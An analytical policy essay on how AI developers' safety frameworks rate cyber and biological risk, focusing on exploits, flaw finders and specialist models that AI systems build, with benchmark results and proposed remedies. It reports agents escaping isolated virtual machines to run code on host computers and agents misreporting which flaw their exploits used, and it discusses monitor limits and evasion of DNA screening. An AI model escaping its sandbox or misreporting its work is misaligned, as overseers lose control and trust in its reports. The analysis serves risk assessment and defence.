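A cyber test often ends with a working exploit, whereas a biological test usually ends with a prediction or a plan that can't hurt anybody until someone does laboratory work. An exploit is software, so a developer that tests whether its model can write one is already testing a kind of tool building. The result is also easier to check, because testers can run the exploit against a practice target and see whether it gets in.

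In the hospital engineer example, an exploit would break into only one type of patient monitor, while her flaw-finding program could also examine next year's monitors. A specialist model she trained on past flaws might even recognise flaws that no fixed rule describes. All three would still run after she cancelled her subscription, but the published tests cover them very unevenly. The table uses OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra, which are the most detailed.

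| What the model must produce | Example of a test | Does the result work without the model? | Rating the test informs |
|---|---|---|---|
| An exploit | ExploitBench, with 41 known browser flaws | Yes, on unpatched machines | Cybersecurity |
| A completed attack | CyScenarioBench, with long attacks in many steps | No | Cybersecurity |
| A reusable flaw-finding program | None listed | Yes | None |
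| A trained specialist model | PostTrainBench Lite, which involves fine-tuning a small language model | Yes | AI self-improvement |

### How Astra reached Critical

A model meets OpenAI's Critical threshold if it can, without help, build exploits for unknown flaws in many hardened systems, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack when given a high-level goal. OpenAI's evidence for Astra is mostly about exploits.

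ExploitBench uses flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. For each flaw, the model gets the source code, a short description and the patch that fixed it. Graders look for 16 signs of progress towards full control. A model that shows 8 of them scores 50% on that flaw, and one that can run arbitrary code scores 100%. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 100% across all 41 flaws, even at its lowest reasoning setting.

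Some of that score may come from memory. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the assigned flaw and instead used a different published one that it recalled. OpenAI therefore made a new test set from 20 serious V8 flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. Astra gained full control far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it also found and used two previously unknown flaws.

OpenAI's experts then gave Astra the source code of a widely used browser and an operating-system kernel, along with standard research tools and up to 64 helper agents. The experts could supervise the work for safety and check the results but couldn't offer ideas. Astra built a working exploit for the browser in 29 hours. The experts later found that this copy of the browser lacked some of the protections in the public release, and Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt its exploit. Astra also went from an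 ordinary user's account to full control of the operating system within 12 hours.

Those extra 12 hours matter for judging exploits as tools, because someone who had only the original exploit would have had to adapt it without Astra, which a novice probably couldn't do. Other exploits keep working for longer. Irregular, a security company, tested the model for OpenAI. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes a flaw that Astra found in a popular database system, which Irregular reproduced across several release lines, including the newest.

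Irregular's results also show how much judgement the Critical rating involved. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges on real software and hardware, compared with 34 for Sol, but it solved none of the seven hardest. Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. OpenAI's own experts did see Astra break into a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, though two products may not count as "many". The Frontier Model Forum notes that companies haven't agreed on what counts as best practice in security, so two careful testers could disagree about whether a target is hardened. Given this doubt, OpenAI seems to have chosen the more cautious rating.

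Astra's rating is the same under the narrow and broad readings, because the threshold names the ability to write exploits. The readings could give different results for a model that falls just short. In testing, GPT-5.6 Sol found flaws in two browsers and produced some building blocks of an exploit, but it didn't complete one that worked from start to finish. OpenAI kept it below Critical while conceding that benchmarks "cannot capture every way a model may be used or combined with other tools". If Sol could have written a program that did the missing part, the two together might have been as dangerous as a model that OpenAI rates Critical.

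The system card does include one case in which finished software does the damage. Its three catastrophic scenarios are disruption of critical infrastructure, a major intrusion into financial systems, and someone using Astra to develop a "wormable exploit against a widely deployed system". Such an exploit would keep spreading after the attacker stopped using Astra. OpenAI asks whether the model reduces the expertise, time, cost or effort that an attack needs. Both a worm's author and a stranger who received a flaw-finding program would benefit in all four ways, but the scenarios include only the worm.

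### A cheaper Critical model

GPT-6.1 Terra, which OpenAI released in October 2026, also reached Critical. Terra is a general model that operates desktop software. OpenAI gives the example of reading invoices and entering the details into an accounting program. According to Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI’s Critical cyber threshold*, Terra keeps the protections OpenAI built for Astra.

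There is much less evidence for Terra's rating than for Astra's. Help Net Security reports OpenAI's results for professional tasks, coding and prompts that tend to cause errors, but no cyber scores. Terra solved 50.3% of the tasks in a test of command-line coding, and OpenAI still recommends Astra for the most complex programming. A model can therefore be rated Critical in cybersecurity without being the company's best model for programming.

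Terra's price matters more for tool building. OpenAI says Terra matches Astra on a test of professional tasks at a tenth of the price per token (the chunks of text developers charge for). If both models needed the same number of tokens to write and debug a flaw-finding program, a job that cost $10,000 with Astra would cost $1,000 with Terra. The saving would be smaller if Terra made more mistakes, which seems likely on a large program. But more people could afford to try, and they could share each finished program at no further cost.

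### GPT-6 Cyber

OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* announced a specialist version of Astra on 5 November 2026. The company trained it to find flaws, show how attackers could exploit them and help write fixes. OpenAI rated the model Critical, up from High for its predecessor, GPT-5.6-Cyber.

ExploitGym requires a model to turn a specified flaw into an attack on a remote target. GPT-6 Cyber succeeded in 48.5% of cases and its predecessor in 32.1%. The original benchmark has 869 challenges, and a model gets no credit for partial progress or for breaking in through a different flaw. Excluding other flaws makes sense for measuring a particular skill, but it can understate the danger, since an attacker wouldn't care which flaw they used.

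Business Today's *An AI model that can hack?* (2026) also reports that GPT-6 Cyber completed 95% of its tasks against common business software and found 40.3% of the flaws in a test where it had no access to the source code. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026) adds that, in controlled tests, agents using GPT-6 Cyber and other OpenAI models escaped from isolated virtual machines and ran code on the host computers.

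Nearly all these figures come from OpenAI. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams* warns that independent verification is limited. The Firefox result has the best outside support, because Mozilla, which makes the browser, classified the 81 flaws as high severity and began releasing fixes.

### The 948 Linux exploits

In mid-October, OpenAI used the model, then unreleased, to search the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs many phones, servers and supercomputers. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s upcoming AI model built 948 working Linux root exploits* (2026), one group of AI agents picked out the security-relevant parts of the kernel that a user with few privileges can reach, about 7% of the code. Another group found 2,308 possible flaws there in 12 hours. Other agents tried to trigger each one on isolated machines and reproduced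 1,724. The last agents wrote 1,169 exploits that gave an ordinary user full control, and OpenAI traced these to 948 distinct flaws.

The exploits work only if the attacker already has an account on the machine. NDTV reports that 588 of the 948 flaws were previously unknown, so somebody already knew about the other 360.

In an early run, the agents claimed 200 successful exploits, but human reviewers found that 20 of these had reached full control through an unknown flaw instead of the assigned one. OpenAI then added an independent check. Such a mistake could lead defenders to patch the wrong flaw, but it would make no difference to an attacker with a copy of the exploit.

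OpenAI's system for this work is a scaffold, since it sends tasks to a model at every stage. Its results varied widely depending on the model. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol produced 166 exploits with the same scaffold.

| Model | Exploits | Cost | Cost per exploit |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, July 2026 | 166 | $513,690 | about $3,090 |
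| GPT-6 Cyber, October 2026 | 948 | $1,213,430 | about $1,280 |

The July figures come from Enter.co's *OpenAI*. OpenAI spent more than twice as much in October, which accounts for part of the increase. At July's cost per exploit, the October budget would have produced about 392 exploits, so GPT-6 Cyber still produced about 2.4 times as many for the same money. The comparison is imperfect because the kernel changes constantly, and later searches may cover code that is easier or harder to exploit.

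A thief who copied the scaffold without either model would have a list of instructions and nothing to carry them out. Connecting it to a freely downloadable model would make it somewhat useful again, though probably much less useful than it was with GPT-6 Cyber. People appear to have designed this scaffold, but the same would be true of one that a model wrote.

The 948 exploits are different because anyone with a copy of one can use it on an unpatched machine. OpenAI gave them a hypothetical value of $18.9 million to $66.3 million, based on the $20,000 to $70,000 that hacking competitions have paid for a similar exploit. The estimate is high, since these competitions normally pay only for unknown flaws and wouldn't buy hundreds at full price. Even at a small fraction of that value, finished exploits are worth something to people who had no part in making them.

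### Who rates a specialist model

OpenAI trained GPT-5.6-Cyber and GPT-6 Cyber as specialist models, and it gave each its own rating because it made and released them. They show how specialist training can change a model's behaviour, its ability or both.

The largest reported change in GPT-5.6-Cyber was that it refused fewer requests. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6-Cyber responded to 95% of requests for advanced security work, while the ordinary GPT-5.6 Sol responded to 1.5%. OpenAI still rated both models High. The ratings are meant to reflect what a model can do with its refusals removed, so fewer refusals shouldn't raise a rating by themselves. OpenAI also reported some gain in skill, with GPT-5.6-Cyber doing better than Sol on an ExploitGym test.

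GPT-6 Cyber showed a clearer gain in ability. Help Net Security reports that it did better than Astra on most cyber tasks, including those that Astra attempted without refusing. OpenAI's framework has no level above Critical, so the specialist GPT-6 Cyber and the general model Astra received the same rating.

Suppose a security company uses GPT-6 Cyber to prepare thousands of training examples and fine-tune a freely downloadable model. The new model might be capable enough for a High rating. OpenAI doesn't have to test models that its customers build, and the security company may have no safety framework of its own. GPT-6 Cyber has safeguards such as monitoring and a rule that requests must come from approved networks. None of these would apply to the new model if the company published its weights.

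The specialist would therefore affect a rating only if OpenAI counted it towards the rating of GPT-6 Cyber, as the broad reading requires. Counting such a specialist would not change the rating of a model already at Critical. It could change the rating of a general model at High, or of one just below High that was unusually good at training other models.

OpenAI already has a test that could help. In PostTrainBench Lite, a general model gets a small language model, one graphics processor and five hours, and must improve the small model's score on a given exam. The mark is

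*(score after training − score before training) ÷ (reference score − score before training)*

where the reference is a professionally tuned version of the same small model. If the small model scores 20 before training and 50 afterwards, and the reference scores 60, the mark is 30 ÷ 40 = 0.75. A model that beats the reference gets 1.

The exams cover mathematics, programming and the use of software functions, and the results inform the rating for AI self-improvement. OpenAI could add an exam on finding security flaws and use the results for the cybersecurity rating too. The small models in the test have at most 4 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), so a good result wouldn't prove that Astra could train a powerful hacking model, but the results would at least show whether the ability was growing.

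### Attacks that need the model throughout

An attack range is a practice network that testers ask a model to break into. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has one called The Last Ones, in which an attack takes 32 steps. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol completed it in 7 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 2 of 10. With so few attempts, two equally good models would show a gap at least that large about 7% of the time.

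To succeed on the range, a model must be present throughout, because it has to notice what each step reveals and use that to choose the next one. Someone could record the commands from a successful attempt and replay them on an identical network, but the recording would soon fail on a network with different machines. The range therefore measures the harm a model does directly, and a model would get the same score whether or not it left useful programs behind.

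Irregular's long attack scenarios have the same limit. Astra solved 9 of 10 at least once and averaged a 59% success rate, compared with 27% for Sol. Help Net Security also quotes Dragos, an industrial security company, on a model that explored a mock power plant with almost no instructions and found two previously unknown flaws in engineering software. An exploit for either flaw could still be used after the exercise, but finding a way around the plant required the model's continuing judgement.

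A model may write many small programs during such an attack. Testers could save these, give them to people without access to the model, and see how much of the attack they could repeat on a slightly different network. This would take little extra work because the attempts already take place, and it would separate the value of the model's judgement from that of its software.

### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

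Anthropic tests for many of the same abilities, but its current policy has no cyber threshold. Claude Mythos Preview solved every challenge in Cybench, a public set of security exercises, on the first attempt. Anthropic also reported that the model found several flaws in the Linux kernel, many of which an attacker could trigger remotely. Neowin's *OpenAI's new GPT-5.5-Cyber tops Claude Mythos 5 in vulnerability benchmark* compares two later models, one of them a specialized model that OpenAI built on GPT-5.5.

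The Frontier Model Forum's report preserves the cyber wording from Anthropic's older policy, which covered the ability to "significantly enhance or automate sophisticated destructive cyber attacks". The policy's examples included finding chains of unknown flaws and "developing complex malware". Malware works without the model that wrote it, so the older wording covered at least one kind of tool building. A Claude model that wrote dangerous malware for a person to launch later could have been relevant to that threshold even if Claude never attacked anything itself.

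Google DeepMind already looks for skill in developing attack tools, and a test of that skill could include having Gemini build a program that keeps finding flaws after Gemini has stopped. If Gemini scored well, the company would still have to estimate how much the program added to expected harm.

### Whether a security tool keeps its value

Exploits become less useful as people install patches. Ten days after OpenAI's October search began, Linux maintainers had merged fixes for 61 of the 948 flaws, and fixes for another 43 were on the way. A merged fix protects a computer only after the owner installs an update. Suppose, for illustration, that someone stole all 948 exploits and that patches disabled 5% of those still working each week. About 340 would still work after 20 weeks (948 × 0.95²⁰).

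A flaw-finding program can stay useful for longer because it can search new code. CodeQL is a widely used example. A programmer writes a query describing a dangerous pattern, and CodeQL looks for that pattern in any source code it is given. The query runs without an AI model. If GPT wrote a query that reliably found a serious type of flaw, that query would be a model-built tool, even if it were only a page long.

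In June 2026, OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026) announced an updated security plugin for Codex, the company's coding agent. The plugin scans code, checks whether a suspected flaw is real and proposes a patch. Neowin reports that it also works with CodeQL queries and can sort through findings from existing scanners. The plugin is a scaffold, because Codex does the reasoning. A company that cancelled its subscription would lose that reasoning but could keep any queries it had saved.

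It is uncertain how useful those queries would be. The October search depended on a model's judgement at several stages, from choosing which code to read to working out how to exploit a flaw, whereas a fixed query only matches patterns. It may also produce many false alarms, which somebody would have to check by hand without the model. An expert could do this slowly, but a novice might not be able to. Reusable scanners therefore seem likely to help skilled attackers more than unskilled ones, unless the scanners also write the exploits.

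A developer could measure this directly. OpenAI already uses SEC-bench Pro, a benchmark of 183 confirmed flaws in two browsers' JavaScript engines. Testers could show a general model 100 of them, ask it to write a flaw-finding program, switch the model off and count how many of the other 83 flaws the program finds. Suppose the program finds 20, a free scanner finds 12 and the model itself finds 50. The program would then find 40% as many flaws as the model, and 8 more than the scanner, which anyone can already use. The testers would need recent flaws, as with ExploitBench, so that the model couldn't write remembered answers into its program. They should also count false alarms, since a program that flags every line of code would find all 83 flaws.

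Knowledge of the flaws can also be useful without the model that found them. OpenAI expects that within a few years "even less capable models may be able to develop exploits once disclosed", meaning once the flaws are public. An attacker who had lost access to GPT-6 Cyber could then give a list of its findings to a weaker model on his own computer, where no developer screens his requests. New techniques could spread in a similar way. In a sample of 166 exploits from the October search, OpenAI's researchers counted 10 methods that were new to them and that outside experts didn't recognise either. OpenAI withheld the details, but anyone who learned one of these methods could apply it to other flaws without the model that invented it.

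## Which harms go uncounted under each reading

Developers' safeguards mostly act on the general model, so they can stop a dangerous tool only while the model is building it. A harm can count toward a threshold even if no safeguard applies to it, and safeguards can also apply to harms that don't count.

### While the model builds the tool

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic list safeguards against misuse such as refusals, classifiers, monitoring, bans and vetted access. All the safeguards they list act on requests to the general model or on the accounts that send them.

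A building project gives the developer more chances to notice misuse than a single dangerous question does. If a monitor has an independent 1% chance of flagging each request, it will catch a project of 200 requests about 87% of the time (1 − 0.99²⁰⁰). But most requests in a software project concern routine matters such as file formats and error messages, so the chance per request may be much lower. If it is 0.01%, the monitor will catch the project about 2% of the time.

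Looking at the requests together should work better. Help Net Security's *OpenAI previews privacy-focused system for detecting AI misuse* (2026) reports that OpenAI's existing safeguards evaluated requests individually, while a planned system would look for patterns across related ones. The system is meant for business customers whose prompts and answers OpenAI doesn't keep. When it detects a possible risk, OpenAI learns the type of activity but doesn't see the content. OpenAI could then ban a customer who was building an attack program, but it would have no copy to give antivirus companies unless the customer shared one.

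Bans also don't stop people from using copies already sold. Anthropic (2025) described a criminal who used Claude to develop several versions of ransomware, which locks victims' files until they pay. He sold the ransomware on internet forums for $400 to $1,200. Anthropic thought he depended on AI to produce working malware. Banning such a seller stops him from using that account to write new versions, but his buyers can keep using the old ones, and they may never have had a Claude account.

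Sharing what a developer has learned can reach further than a ban, because authorities and other companies can look for a tool after it has left the builder's hands. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including cyber operations and biological misuse. Anthropic shared intelligence with authorities and other companies where appropriate.

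Better safeguards on a model don't remove the tools people have already built with it. Suppose customers build ten dangerous tools a month with a new model. After six months, the developer improves its filters and the rate falls by 95%, to one tool every two months. By the end of the year, customers have built 63 tools, 60 of them before the improvement. The filters would reduce direct misuse of the model immediately, but the 60 older tools become less useful only as defenders adapt. Defenders may adapt quickly to an exploit but slowly to a program that designs proteins.

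### Weights, copies and checks inside the tool

All three developers protect their general models' weights, but if Claude trains a specialist model for a customer, the specialist's weights are a separate file on the customer's computer. A specialist with 4 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 8 gigabytes and fits on a memory stick. Protecting Claude's weights doesn't make that file any harder to steal, and if the customer publishes it, anyone can download it.

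The builder can put checks into the tool. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit organisation, recommends that biological design tools screen what users enter and what the tools produce, according to *BioFirewall* (2026). It also recommends cryptographic signatures on information about each design, so that investigators can trace its origin. These checks can work well if the builder keeps the tool on a server and lets people use it through a website, but someone with a copy of the source code can delete them.

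A few measures in the frameworks could reduce the damage from an attack by a person who has only the tool, regardless of who built it. OpenAI's guidelines include contributing to pandemic preparedness once a model is Critical in biology, and to better cyber defence once a model is High in cybersecurity, but OpenAI doesn't specify how much it will contribute or by when. Anthropic plans to make policy recommendations on detecting and responding to novel weapons.

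### Three cases

Three invented cases make the differences between the frameworks easier to see. In each, the general model's direct help stays below every threshold, but the harm done with the tool is severe enough to reach one if that harm counts. Without this assumption, the two readings could give the same result.

- (a) Four people with science degrees and almost no laboratory experience get a general model to build a biological design tool. They cancel their subscription and use the tool to help make a known type of weapon.
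- (b) A university laboratory uses a general model to build a protein-design tool for vaccine research and publishes it. A trained microbiologist, working alone with little money, uses it to develop a novel weapon.
- (c) A customer gets a general model to build a program that finds software flaws and writes exploits for them. He sells it to anyone who pays, and some buyers attack hospitals and power companies.

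| Case | Developer | Threshold reached, narrow reading | Threshold reached, broad reading | Would a published test notice? | Would a safeguard apply? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Novices | Anthropic | No | Yes, CB-1 | Probably not | Yes, during building |
| (a) Novices | OpenAI | No | Yes, High | Probably not | Yes, during building |
| (a) Novices | Google DeepMind | No | Yes, if a reference scenario covers it | Probably not | Yes, during building |
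| (b) Laboratory | Anthropic | No | Doubtful, CB-2 | In part | Probably not |
| (b) Laboratory | OpenAI | No | Probably, Critical | In part | Perhaps, through rules on publishing |
| (b) Laboratory | Google DeepMind | No | Doubtful | Probably not | Probably not |
| (c) Seller | Anthropic | No cyber threshold | No cyber threshold | In part | Yes, during building |
| (c) Seller | OpenAI | No | Yes, High | In part | Yes, during building |
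| (c) Seller | Google DeepMind | No | Yes, if the attacks have a high impact | Perhaps | Yes, during building |

Case (a) fits the broad reading best, because the people the model helped are the ones who do the harm. The narrow reading gives an odd result here, because it would count designs if the model ran the finished tool for the group just before they cancelled, but not if the group ran the same tool themselves the next day.

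The published tests would probably miss case (a), because Anthropic and OpenAI both use their tests of tool building to judge whether a model has reached the thresholds for novel weapons. For novices, they mostly test advice and planning. The safeguards seem more likely to catch this case, because people with so little training would need a lot of help, and some of their requests would probably reveal their purpose. They would also still have to do the laboratory work, so this may be the case least likely to end in severe harm. The reading makes little practical difference for the newest Claude and GPT models, which already have the safeguards for known weapons because of their direct abilities.

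In case (b), the microbiologist falls outside Anthropic's description of CB-2, which concerns a well-funded team using the model. The threshold could still apply if Claude could have built the same tool for such a team, and the team could then have finished the work without a world-leading specialist. But the tool may have depended on the laboratory's own expertise. OpenAI's Critical threshold covers enabling an expert, whether or not the expert uses the model, so it probably applies if the model did much of the building. Under Google DeepMind's framework, the microbiologist has few enough resources to count. The harm may still go uncounted, because a footnote describes misuse as threat actors using the model, and only the laboratory used Gemini.

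Safeguards are also weakest in case (b). Anthropic exempts some trusted users from its classifiers, and a vaccine laboratory is the kind of user these exemptions are meant for. The laboratory would also pass identity checks, because it is real. OpenAI's usage policies could forbid publishing the tool, but that would stop other researchers from checking or using it.

Case (c) resembles Anthropic's ransomware case, although a program that keeps finding new flaws would be worth more than a few versions of ransomware. Anthropic has no cyber threshold that this case could reach, but it can still monitor the work and ban the customer. Google DeepMind's footnote is less of an obstacle here than in case (b), because someone who sells break-in software to any buyer is plausibly a threat actor himself.

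OpenAI's tests of exploit writing measure only part of what the seller needs. OpenAI already rates Astra as Critical, so counting his program could matter only for a lower-rated model, such as one that programs well but carries out attacks poorly. Monitoring might miss him, because his requests could look just like those of an honest security company.

### What each reading leaves out

The narrow reading leaves out all the harm that people do with finished tools, which was 80 of the 130 expected deaths a year in the earlier numerical example. This omission matters less when a model's direct abilities already put it over the threshold. It matters most when a model becomes good at building specialists before it becomes good at the specialists' work.

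The broad reading includes those deaths, but only if the developer estimates them properly. The example assumed a 10% chance that someone would use the model to build the dangerous tool. A developer that has never tested the model's ability to build such tools might guess 2%. The tool part then falls from 80 to 16 (0.02 × 0.08 × 10,000), which brings the total to 66, below the threshold of 100. The developer therefore reaches the same conclusion as under the narrow reading. Better tests of that ability would make the 2% guess harder to defend.

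Harm done by people who never used the model can also go uncounted. Anthropic's safety arguments concern people who use or steal its models, and a developer that studies its own customers will learn little about the people who buy tools from them. In the ransomware case, Anthropic might have learned from Claude's logs how the seller wrote the program, but not how many people bought it or whom they attacked. A developer could look for tools its models wrote on criminal forums, as security companies do with other malware, although it would often struggle to prove which model had written them.

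Some attackers don't count even if they use the model directly. An expert who wants to make a known weapon faster is not a novice, as OpenAI's High threshold requires, and is not developing anything novel, as its Critical threshold requires. Anthropic's two thresholds leave a similar gap. The gap has some justification, because an expert can often make a known weapon already and gains less from help. But a tool that cut two years of work to two months would still add a good deal of risk. Google DeepMind would count this expert if he had little money, but would leave out a state programme.

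Harm done with tools whose builders meant no harm is probably the hardest gap to close, because biologists routinely publish their tools. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, cites a count of 1,107 AI-enabled biological tools from 76 countries. Researchers released them nearly twice as fast in 2023 and 2024 as in the previous four years. General models probably contributed little to most of these tools, because they were much worse at programming then. But general models will build a growing share of ordinary scientific software, nearly all of it for people with good intentions.

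### Clearer wording

The easiest remedy is to add a sentence to each threshold, which could read: *help includes anyone's use of software that the model wholly or largely built, unless people could readily have obtained equivalent software without a general model.* "Anyone's" would cover recipients and the customers of innocent builders. The exception would exclude compilers and other software that adds almost nothing to what attackers already have.

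This sentence would settle case (a) for all three developers. In case (b), it wouldn't fully settle the question for Anthropic, because the lone microbiologist isn't a well-funded team, and Google DeepMind would also have to change its footnote on misuse. In case (c), Anthropic has no cyber threshold to add the sentence to.

Revising a threshold's text takes little work. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic reworded its threshold for novel weapons this way in May 2026. The larger burden comes afterwards, because a developer that counts harm from tools may reach thresholds sooner and have to block more requests. Legitimate biologists and security engineers would bear much of that burden.

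A developer might also worry that its competitors would keep their vaguer wording and release similar models with fewer restrictions. Google DeepMind similarly thinks some safeguards have much less social value unless the whole industry adopts them. This worry is a better reason for developers to agree on the wording together than to leave it unclear. A company could also openly choose the narrow reading. That would prevent no harm by itself, but governments and customers would know which harms someone else had to consider.

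### Tests of tool building

Rewording the thresholds would achieve little if developers kept testing only the general model's own answers. Several recent tests are closer to what is needed. *Agentic BAIM-LLM Evaluation (ABLE)* (2026) measures how well language models use protein-design tools. Its findings suggest leading models can lower the barriers to protein design by looking up information, identifying suitable tools and running them. This is useful evidence about whether a model can build a pipeline from existing programs, since choosing the programs is much of the work, but weaker evidence about whether it can train a new specialist model.

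*ABC-Bench* (2026) tests AI agents on biological tasks relevant to security, including the design of DNA fragments for assembly. According to *BioFirewall*, agents did better than the median human expert. Researchers also used a laboratory robot to run protocols the models had written, and it assembled DNA with the expected sequence. In a similar test of tool building, a model could write a design program for a harmless target, and a laboratory could check whether the program's designs worked.

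Computing costs are not a strong objection to the simpler versions, because Anthropic's protein-shell task already has Claude train a predictor. The company could set a cut-off for the result. Trials with people cost far more, so a developer could reserve them for models that do well on the automated tests.

A more serious objection is that a successful test can produce a dangerous tool. If a model builds an excellent exploit finder during testing, the developer has to protect that program as carefully as the model's weights, or delete it. In biology, testing with harmless stand-ins avoids most of this problem, but leaves some doubt about whether the result carries over to the dangerous case. Stand-ins work less well in cybersecurity, because a program that finds flaws in old software may also find them in current software.

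### Rules for specialist models

A government or a group of research funders could also set thresholds for specialist models. This would help in case (b), where the general model's developer has little reason to intervene but the published tool may still need a safety review. The thresholds would have to depend on what the specialist model can do, because a limit based on computing power, like the one in California's law, would miss a small model trained on unusually dangerous data.

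The number of builders makes review difficult. If one person needed two weeks to review each of the 1,107 tools in the published count, the reviews would take about 48 years of full-time work, at 46 working weeks a year. Reviewers would need a quick way to set aside the many tools with no plausible use in a weapon. Even then, rules in one country wouldn't bind a laboratory in another, and the group in case (a) would ignore them. The rules would mainly affect honest researchers, so they would help if innocent builders are the main concern, but they would be an inefficient way to deal with criminals.

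*BioFirewall* proposes screening at the design stage, when an AI agent is writing genetic sequences and before anyone orders the DNA. A university could require this for the tools it hosts, so that strangers' use of a laboratory's website would be screened, even if the laboratory's own use might not need to be. Publishing a tool's full code would remove that protection, so the proposal would work best with a rule that the riskiest tools stay on a server. Under that rule, researchers would have less freedom to inspect and adapt one another's software.

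### Controlled access to biological data

A general model can write training code, but it can't produce reliable measurements of how real organisms behave. Restricting the most sensitive measurements would therefore make dangerous specialist models harder to build, whichever general model the builder used. A data archive could check who applicants are and what they plan to do, and let them train models on its computers without downloading the data.

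Some developers of biological models have tried the related approach of leaving hazardous data out of training. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* reports evidence that this isn't enough alone, because people can fine-tune the finished model for harmful purposes. That supports controlling the data directly, since filtering one model's training set leaves the data available to anyone who wants to train the model on it later.

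Controls can't withdraw what researchers have already published, and Astra's result on the protein-shell test suggests that a small amount of data may be enough to build something useful. The controls would also slow legitimate vaccine work, especially at small laboratories that lack staff to handle applications. Somebody would have to decide which data are sensitive before anyone knows everything the data could reveal.

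The laboratory in case (b) would probably pass the checks. Its published model could then give people who would have failed the checks some of what it had learned from the restricted data. Access agreements would therefore have to cover the release of models trained on the data as well as the data itself. The checks and agreements don't help in case (c), because the source code a flaw finder needs is often public for good reasons.

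### Screening DNA orders

Companies that make DNA to order can compare each order with known dangerous sequences and check the customer's identity. These checks happen when somebody uses a design, so they apply no matter who built the tool or why.

Design tools can weaken DNA screening. *BioFirewall* describes research from 2025 in which open-source protein-design models produced variants of dangerous proteins that existing screening software missed. The researchers then worked with four DNA companies on patches that improved detection. Such a patch works against every copy of a tool, but only at companies that install it. On *ABC-Bench*, agents beat the median expert on tasks that included evading this screening. However, a design that gets past the software may not work in a laboratory.

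False alarms are the main drawback of stricter screening. Suppose companies receive a million orders a year, of which 20 are dangerous. Software that catches 95% of the dangerous orders and wrongly flags 0.5% of the others would catch 19 of the 20 and flag about 5,000 harmless ones. Staff would have to examine more than 260 harmless orders for each dangerous one they found. A company that skipped the checks could charge less and deliver sooner, and an attacker needs only one such company. Stricter screening therefore depends on nearly every supplier taking part, which probably requires governments to make it compulsory.

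Screening would help in both biological cases if the attackers had to order DNA, but it wouldn't help with most chemical weapons, which need no DNA.

### Fixing flaws before attackers find them

Patching plays a similar role in cybersecurity, because it can protect against tools already in circulation. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls the present "a defender's window", a brief period in which AI may give defenders an advantage. OpenAI wants defenders to find and fix weaknesses before strong offensive abilities become widely available. It also proposes that governments require AI developers, model hosts, and organisational and individual users to secure the systems they control.

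This would help in case (c) even if the seller had already disappeared. But his program can look for new flaws, so defenders would have to keep searching too, preferably with better tools than his. OpenAI has a commercial interest in selling them those tools, although that doesn't make the advice wrong.

Defenders who publish their own tools can also take precautions. The hospital engineer could share her program privately with other hospitals first and wait before releasing it publicly. The wait would have to be long, because OpenAI says insecure software and underfunded maintenance have been problems for decades. Some hospitals would still be running unpatched monitors when she published.
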